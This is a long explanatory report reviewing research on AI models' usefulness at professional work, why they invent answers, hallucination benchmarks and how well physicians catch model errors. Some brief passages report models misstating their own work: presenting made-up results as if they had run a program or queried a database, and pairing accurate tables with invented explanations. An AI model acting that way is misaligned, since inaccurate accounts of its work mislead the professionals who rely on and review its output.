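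*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor, though, on a task analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

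If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so the failures may not last long. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. A test that drops tasks once models can do them makes models look less useful than they are across the whole job. But the test covers only a few tasks at one organisation, whose staff set the standard and graded the work.

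*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a separate test of open-ended research, with similar results, in which models had to invent a new technique for training AI. The models' best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing but achieved at most 15% of the improvement that human researchers had obtained with a recent method the models had never seen.

People can still contribute a lot to work of this kind. In the formula for human review, a reviewer can lower accuracy only by spoiling right answers. If none of the model's reports is good enough to use as it stands, the reviewer has no usable report to spoil, and every successful repair is a gain. But an employee could also write the report without the model, and Epoch's test does not show whether repairing the model's draft would be quicker or give a better result.

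### Do novices or experts gain more?

The consultants who scored lowest on a first task without AI improved most when they got GPT-4, but those in the top half also improved. In the first legal trial, too, the weakest students gained most in quality where the model helped at all. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite similar results for customer support staff. In a study of law school exams, weak students improved greatly with AI, while strong students did worse.

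Some of the difference among consultants may be a statistical effect. People who score badly on one test often had some bad luck and tend to score closer to average on the next, with or without help. Scores on the first task were a weak guide to later performance. After allowing for access to GPT-4, a consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored about 0.17 points higher on the main task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared the two halves using only consultants who had GPT-4, so their comparison does not remove this effect.

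There is also a simple reason to expect weaker people to gain more. Suppose a person who scores H alone works with a model that scores M, and the result is a weighted average in which the model's answer has weight w. The person's gain is then

w × (M − H)

With M = 70 and w = 0.5, someone who would score 50 alone rises to 60, while someone who would score 80 falls to 75. This is the pattern in the law exams. It also fits the strategy case, where most consultants could find the right answer and GPT-4 led some of them away from it.

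The formula fails when people can tell good suggestions from bad ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a study in Kenya in which high-performing small-business owners benefited from an AI's advice and low performers tended to do worse. An owner has to decide which suggestions suit the business and then carry them out, so the benefit depends on judgement that the model does not supply. By contrast, a model can write most of a press release. This difference between tasks could explain much of the disagreement between studies.

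Studies also differ in what they mean by "expert". The consultants' skill was measured by their score on one short task, and all of them were early in their careers. METR's developers were experts in a particular project, which gave them knowledge that the model lacked. A consultant's time at the firm made no clear difference on the shoe tasks, but on the strategy case, those who had been there a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right, averaged over the groups with and without GPT-4. Experience seems to have mattered more on the strategy case, where the model was unreliable.

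Outside an experiment, people also choose whether to use a model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that early users are more often men and people confident with technology. A tool that narrows gaps among its users could therefore still widen them across a profession.

Better models should change who gains. If M rises to 95 in the example and w stays at 0.5, the weaker person goes from 50 to 72.5 and the stronger one from 80 to 87.5. Both now benefit and the gap between them halves, but both do worse than the model alone.

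## When is a model likely to invent an answer?

A model is most likely to invent an answer when a question calls for a specific detail that appeared rarely or never in its training text, or for the contents of a document it wasn't given. Professionals who recognise such questions can focus their checking on them. Asking the model the same question several times, or asking how confident it is, also exposes some inventions, but neither method reliably catches a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

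### Why models invent

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which developers fit a "base model" to a very large amount of text. The model can learn spelling from that text because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, since nothing else about a person reveals the date. If the text never gives someone's birthday, the right date looks no more likely than any of the 364 wrong ones. But sentences about birthdays normally contain a date, so the base model produces one.

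A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how often a model will be asked for facts that are missing from it. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. About 20% of any further birthday statements would then probably be about people whose birthday the text never gave. A base model asked about the same mix of people would have to guess about 20% of the time, and nearly all those guesses would be wrong.

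Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate for arbitrary facts like these, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, E is the number of plausible wrong answers and N is the number of statements. The last term, δ, measures the base model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. The limit is informative only when N is large. With s = 0.20, E = 364, N = 100 million and perfect calibration, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) has an earlier version of the result that did not allow "I don't know" as an answer.

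The limit applies to base models, not to finished products. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never invent anything if it used a calculator and a fixed list of answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Developers can also use later training to make a model decline more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

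Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 on average if it always guesses and 60 if it declines when unsure. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores 40 on average and declining still scores 60. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions, which would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 90%, a mistake loses nine points. Their account of the incentives is persuasive, but they did not train models under different scoring rules to test it.

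### Which questions carry the most risk?

| What the question asks for | Why a model may invent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An exact citation or quotation | The format is easy to learn, but the names, numbers and wording are arbitrary | A ruling that supports an argument, with its page number |
| An exact figure or date | Many nearby values look equally plausible | The year in which a philosopher introduced a phrase |
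| An obscure person or place | The training text contains few mentions or none | The career of a little-known researcher |
| An event after the training data ends | The text cannot contain it, and older facts may look current | An October ruling, when the training data ends in June |
| Something that rests on a false premise | A fluent answer usually accepts what the question assumes | Why a court overturned a ruling that still stands |
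| A document the model lacks or cannot open | A plausible summary is easy to compose without it | A summary of an attached contract, when nothing is attached |

Measured rates of invention vary widely between these kinds of question, partly because each test defines invention differently. For legal citations, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes rates of 17% to 33% from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues on legal research tools. These tools search a legal database before they answer, but lawyers who use them still need to open the case.

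*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of exact facts in fields such as law, health and business. One question, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), is in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The model cannot search, and it is told that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. In autumn 2026, two leading models still answered roughly 5% and 22% of the questions wrongly.

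*KGHaluBench* (2026) compared models on descriptions of named entities, such as people and places. Two small, older models each answered 38.8% of questions correctly, but one invented answers to 30% and the other to 59%, because the first declined to answer more often. Larger models can also get facts about obscure people wrong. When the researcher Martin Monperrus asked models for his biography, GPT-5.1 made two false statements, while several others, including Claude Opus 4.5, made none.

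A question about events after the training data ends is harder to score, because the right response is usually to decline or search. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this with questions that a model could not answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models picked one of the four options but reported about 25% confidence in it, which is the chance of a blind guess being right. They might do worse on real events, where an outdated fact can look like the answer. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the end of Claude Fable 5.1's training data, so without a search that model cannot know about a guideline revised that September.

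In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on the situations in the last two rows of the table. According to a summary by hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model handled 80% of false premises honestly. When a prompt referred to a missing attachment or left a blank unfilled, it invented something about 6% of the time. When a prompt required a tool that it didn't have, it did so 15% of the time, compared with 74% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Some earlier models had presented made-up results as if they had run a program or queried a database. Anthropic designed these prompts to provoke mistakes, so the rates in everyday work are probably lower.

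### Knowing more and declining more

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the exact-facts test, reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. A model with a rate of 69% therefore gave wrong answers to 69% of those questions, not 69% of all questions.

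At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The other entries below follow from these figures and are approximate:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
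| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |

The last row matters most to someone deciding whether to check an answer. About one in 14 of Gemini's answers was wrong, compared with one in four of Fable's. Someone who cannot check would be safer with Gemini, but a lawyer who checks every citation anyway may still prefer Fable, which answered nine more questions in every hundred correctly.

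Newer models do not always decline to answer more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was about the same. Claude Fable 5, released in June, led on accuracy but came 15th at avoiding wrong answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Models can also decline too often. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which would make them tiresome to work with.

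The hallucination rates that companies report for their own models depend heavily on how they measure them. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that OpenAI had lowered the model's reported rate from 4.2% to 2% within hours. It also lowered the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance.

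### Asking the same question again

When a model has little to go on, its guesses tend to vary, like the three birthdays DeepSeek gave. Anyone can look for this warning sign. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, building on work by Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues, presented a measure of this variation, called semantic entropy, in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes the steps. Software puts the same question to the model several times, with settings that encourage varied answers. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "the city is Paris" count as one. Finally it computes the entropy, where p is the share of each group:

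H = −Σ p log₂ p

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If they split by meaning into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is about 1.5, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is about 3.3. A professional can do a rough version of this test by asking the question three times, each in a new chat because the model might repeat an earlier answer from the same one.

Semantic entropy fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models each question 15 times and separated the errors that varied from those that never did. They scored semantic entropy by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, but only 0.36 to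 0.54 on those that repeated.

The method's reliability for an ordinary user therefore depends on the mix of errors. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of just 0.595 for semantic entropy on a test across several models, although a detector combining it with 30 other signals reached 0.825. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of one small model's invented answers were identical in all ten attempts.

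Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and always repeats its right answers. If 12% of its 20 errors also repeat, only about 3% of its repeated answers are wrong, so asking again is a useful filter. If half the errors repeat, 11% of its repeated answers are wrong. Larger models may be closer to the second case. Tan and colleagues found that as models grew, errors that varied became much rarer, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. They suspect, but did not test, that some repeated errors come from misconceptions widespread in the training text.

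A different model may be a better check than the same model asked again. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the smaller Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. They tested models from 2024, and newer ones trained on more similar text might share more errors. Two models may also agree because they learned the same mistake from the same web page.

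### How much does stated confidence tell you?

A user can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. They graded the stated probabilities with the Brier score, which takes the gap between each probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), squares it, and averages the squares over all questions. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% would average 0.1875.

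Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it does not measure only how well a model's confidence matches its results. Even so, scores differ too much between models for a reader to trust a stated 90% without knowing which model produced it.

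*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy on a quiz about reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated nearly the same confidence, 97.8%, but was right only 84.3% of the time.

A model's confidence can be much less accurate on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved 10%. Choosing problems this way makes the overconfidence look worse than it would on random problems, because it favors estimates that are too high. But a professional who asks a model which jobs it can handle, and then delegates those, makes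 the same kind of selection.

Later training may be partly responsible. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model but much less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI data reproduced by Kalai and colleagues. Newer models may have regained some of that calibration. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when models judged whether a text was faithful to its source, their stated confidence matched their judgements better in the latest generation than in earlier ones. That result depended on prompts that defined each level of confidence.

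### What search and reasoning change

Reasoning helps when a model has the information but handles it badly. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", perhaps because models process tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and found the one D. But reasoning cannot recover a birthday that the model never saw. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's confidence was more reliable at standard or high reasoning effort than at low effort. They also cite AbstentionBench, though, an earlier study in which extra training in reasoning made models worse at declining questions that had no answer.

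Search can supply the missing fact. In the law students' trial, the group with a retrieval tool included about as many invented sources as students without AI. The remaining errors can be harder to see. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* separates citations to cases that do not exist from those that lead to a real case with a different name. A quick search exposes the first kind, but somebody has to read a real case to find that it does not support the lawyer's argument.

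Sánchez, of the company Toryx, tested six leading models as agents on invented financial documents. Each model first received only the relevant files, then a full folder in which it had to find them. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points for all six when they had to search the folder. With the full folder, the models were right at least 92% of the time when a question required two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% when it required five. With only the relevant files, they still answered just 55% to 86% of the five-step questions correctly, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty.

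The study had only seven five-step questions, and some of its conclusions depended on how its grading software treated near misses. A wrong answer is also not necessarily an invention, since the model may have overlooked or misread a file. But Sánchez describes a real job in which Claude Fable 5 put accurate tables of numbers next to confident explanations it had made up. Someone who spot-checked the numbers would have found them correct and might have trusted the explanations too. This single incident doesn't show how common the problem is, but it shows why each claim needs its own source.

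### Invented cases in court

In August 2025 a federal judge in Arizona sanctioned a lawyer over a brief that cited 19 cases. The judge found 12 of the citations "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported" (Cronkite News, 2025). Three of the cases did not exist, though their citations named real judges.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material from AI. It grew about thirteenfold in a little over a year:

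| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116, from 12 countries |
| June 2026 | 1,545 worldwide |
| October 2026 | 1,492 in the United States alone |

The first count comes from the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the second from the *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the third from the legal technology company Vaquill. Vaquill found that 587 of the American entries involved a lawyer, so professional training does not prevent the mistake. Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of hallucination up to December 2025, but the database also contained many misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Some incidents involved AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, two of the main legal research services.

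These figures cannot show how often models invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. More people are using the tools, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake citations, so the count could rise even if models were improving. The count also leaves out any invented citation that nobody noticed.

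## Can professionals tell when a model is wrong?

Professionals catch some of a model's errors and miss many. In a 2026 study, physicians whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice about two thirds of the time. Those whose first answer was wrong accepted correct advice about as often. Knowing the subject helps, but even specialists and physicians trained in AI follow wrong advice when it is convincing. It is less clear whether people can learn to catch more errors, or whether they lose the ability when they use a model every day.

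### Four skills and two rates

Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether a client can end a lease early and gets a yes, with a case cited. She may know lease law well enough to find the answer odd, and she may know that models tend to produce fake citations. She may also realise that she rarely handles commercial leases, and so give her own doubts less weight. And she may know a way to settle the matter in two minutes, such as opening the case.

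A person can have any of these skills without the others. Knowledge of the field, for example, gives only partial protection against a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

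| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted the bad advice best, but still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The advice did not come from a real AI system, so the figures show how radiologists respond to bad advice, not how often a working product would give it.

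*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more often when its output is hard to verify. Working with a model can also make it harder for people to judge their own limits. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles faster with AI than they later did without it, so their assisted results overstated what they could do alone.

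Two rates measure how well a person uses all these skills together. Both require the person to answer before seeing the model's answer, and both count only cases where one of the two was right and the other wrong:

- Taking correct advice (relative AI reliance): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right, the share in which the person switched to the model's answer.
- Resisting wrong advice (relative self-reliance): of the cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

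The rate at which people take correct advice and the rate at which they resist wrong advice mean little on their own. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never changes an answer scores the reverse.

The two rates also supply the inputs of the break-even formula for human review. Write A for taking correct advice and R for resisting wrong advice. If people change their answers only when they disagree with the model, then:

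c = R × (share of the model's errors on which the person was right at first)

s = (1 − A) × (share of the model's right answers on which the person was wrong at first)

### Forty-six physicians and a model that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured both rates in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026). They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. After answering a question alone, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a system that cites passages it retrieves from guidelines and a textbook. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and then kept or changed their own.

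Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. They took correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. The reported counts show what happened in all 736 decisions:

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
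| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

CORA alone was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians gained a good deal from using it but still did worse than CORA alone. A perfect chooser would have been right in 692, or 94%.

Although the two rates are almost equal, physicians lost 61 answers by rejecting correct advice and 17 by accepting wrong advice, because CORA was right far more often than they were when the two disagreed. The paper's title stresses false reliance, but under-reliance lost more than three times as many correct answers. If physicians had resisted wrong advice at the same rate, they would have had to accept about 85% of the correct advice to match CORA. They corrected 34% of its errors and replaced 10% of its right answers with wrong ones. By the break-even formula, review of that quality beats a model only if the model is right less than about 76% of the time.

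The physicians' judgements of the citations were related to whether CORA's answers were right. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues used the majority rating. CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time when at least one source seemed to support it, and 65.8% of the time when none did. The physicians' own final answers were right 87.7% and 65.5% of the time, respectively.

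Missing support is therefore a good reason to check an answer but a poor reason to reject it outright. CORA got 24 of the 192 questions wrong. A physician who double-checked only the 38 answers without apparent support would have examined 13 of those errors and missed the other 11, which came with a source that most of the physicians considered supportive. Rejecting all 38 would have discarded 25 correct answers.

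Errors of that last sort were the hardest to resist:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Took correct advice | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Chanda and colleagues think physicians often failed to notice when a passage was about the right disease and drug but did not establish the answer. They recommend that such AI systems show whether a source proves an answer or is only about the same subject.

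The figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated them more generously. Their trust would then partly explain why the sources seemed to support the answer. Only an experiment that assigned good and bad citations at random could show how much the citations themselves affected trust. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so some of the overall gain may have come from a second look.

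CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could install on its own computers. It answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly when it ran on GPT-5 instead. Physicians did not work with that version, but they would have found it even harder to beat.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

One possible remedy is to warn professionals about AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians who had already been warned. All were registered in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on what models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

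Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. One group was offered the model's real recommendations, while the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six offered to the other group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the model.

| | Real recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
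|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These differences are averages over all six vignettes. If both groups did equally well on the three vignettes with sound advice, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points and the share of correct first-choice diagnoses by about 37 points on the other three.

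The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to flawed advice from the model after 20 hours of general training. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the trial couldn't test this because every participant had taken the course. It also had no group working without the model, so it doesn't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. In practice, physicians would soon stop using a tool that was wrong half the time, so the result is best read as a measure of what happens when an error does occur.

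Lack of time was probably not the main obstacle. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per vignette, whereas those in the first GPT-4 diagnosis trial had used about nine. Physicians who have learned in a course that models make mistakes still have to work out whether a particular plausible diagnosis is wrong.

### Why people misjudge models

Readers often take the quality of an explanation as evidence that the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed 301 members of the public questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers also recorded the probability the model had computed for each answer, which participants could not see.

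The model's hidden probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where guessing scores 0.5. People who read the model's usual explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and they tended to be overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. The probabilities therefore contained some information about the model's reliability that its text did not convey.

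In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how confident their wording was. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and a level of confidence, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

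Wording also had a large effect, and a more useful one. When the researchers selected responses in which phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's hidden probability, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy better. Their own answers did not improve, though, because they could sense that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to replace it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

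The participants were laypeople and the models are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how a cardiologist would do with a current model. A specialist should be better at replacing a doubtful answer. The effect of length may still apply to experts, since they are busy and a detailed explanation takes longer to check.

People also misjudge where a model will succeed, because they expect its abilities to go together as a person's do. Someone who can do university physics, for example, can nearly always do school arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines this kind of inference. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. They made 18,972 such judgements across 79 tasks.

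Some of the natural inferences from a model's correct answers were wrong. Llama-2-70B answered a question about consumer spending correctly but then failed at basic arithmetic. It correctly identified what David Hume thought morality was based on, but could not pick out which of two actions was clearly wrong. It even failed a question nearly identical to one in which it had correctly tracked the positions of players in a football team.

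Such gaps can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users give it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at simpler, single-variable calculus. A user who sees it solve the harder problems may give it all three kinds, and if they are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong.

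To estimate how much this matters, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict people's expectations and compared them with the actual answers of eight models. When mistakes did little harm, expectations matched GPT-4 best. When users would want to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 narrowly came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for the best of the eight. This was a simulation with models from 2023, and it mainly shows that improving a model doesn't automatically make it easier to predict.

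In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians rated models' analyses of clinical cases and generally gave higher ratings to models with higher benchmark scores. But the ratings rose more slowly as the scores increased, so physicians may have trouble telling a strong model from a slightly stronger one.

### Can people learn to spot the errors?

A more specific kind of training teaches people which tasks a particular model gets wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses. Before and after the lesson, participants said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. Eighteen got better at anticipating its failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

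An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same descriptions and found no gain in the accuracy of people working with the model. Stringham and colleagues point out that both results can be true. A person may realise that the model will probably get a logic question wrong and still be unable to answer it themselves. Professionals should have this problem less often, but nobody in either study was answering questions from their own profession.

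The lesson also made some predictions worse. Participants' accuracy in predicting rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. They seem to have applied the descriptions to questions where they did not fit. The study is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, they saw the same questions twice, and there was no untrained group.

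A deeper difficulty is that lessons about a model's weaknesses go out of date. Stringham and colleagues judge whether a weakness is worth teaching by how often the model fails within that pattern and what share of all its errors the pattern covers. They looked for patterns in which the model fails at least one time in three. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. As a model improves, its remaining errors may be too scattered to fit into a short list of warnings.

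Training in habits might last longer than training in a model's particular weaknesses. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended an AI-literacy workshop asked follow-up questions after 59% of the vague prompts they accepted, compared with 28% for other students. They also judged the model's answers more accurately when the prompt had been specific.

Asking the model follow-up questions is not enough, however. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) compared people who accepted errors planted in a model's answers with people who did not. Those who rejected the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the model's response and then work more independently, while those who accepted them kept returning to the model's text. Some of the people who accepted the errors had doubts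 and questioned the model about them, but adopted its answer anyway. A model that is wrong can usually produce a reassuring reply, so its answer has to be checked against something outside the conversation.

Making evidence easier to inspect doesn't guarantee that people will act on it either. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that displays the evidence for each claim in a model's answer about research papers. Users trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on the model didn't change significantly.

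None of these methods gave people regular feedback on whether they had been right to trust the model. The pooled experiments suggest that such feedback may help.

### Does the skill survive regular use?

Professionals need to be able to do at least part of the work themselves to catch a model's errors. If they lose that ability by leaving the work to the model (deskilling), they will get worse at reviewing its output even as they gain experience with it.

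The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy software that marks possible growths on a video image, not a language model. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had introduced such software. In procedures done without it, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% before the software was introduced to 22.4% afterward.

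Margondai and colleagues collect the published objections to the study. Patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both would be expected to if doctors had lost skill. Because the study compared two periods without random assignment, the drop may have had other causes.

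A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, before they had the software, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
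|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures when they worked without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using the software.

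The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. For experienced doctors, its interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The software did not help these doctors to begin with, so they may never have come to depend on it. Among the inexperienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period, and the others had almost two years of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

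Most of the randomized evidence on language models concerns people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The 52 participants, most of them junior engineers, completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research was done. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

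The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), the skill a programmer most needs to review a model's code. Margondai and colleagues cite similar research in aviation, in which pilots who relied on automation kept their manual flying skills but became worse at noticing and diagnosing failures.

Quiz scores seem to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose their own approach, and the more motivated ones may have asked more questions and learned more anyway.

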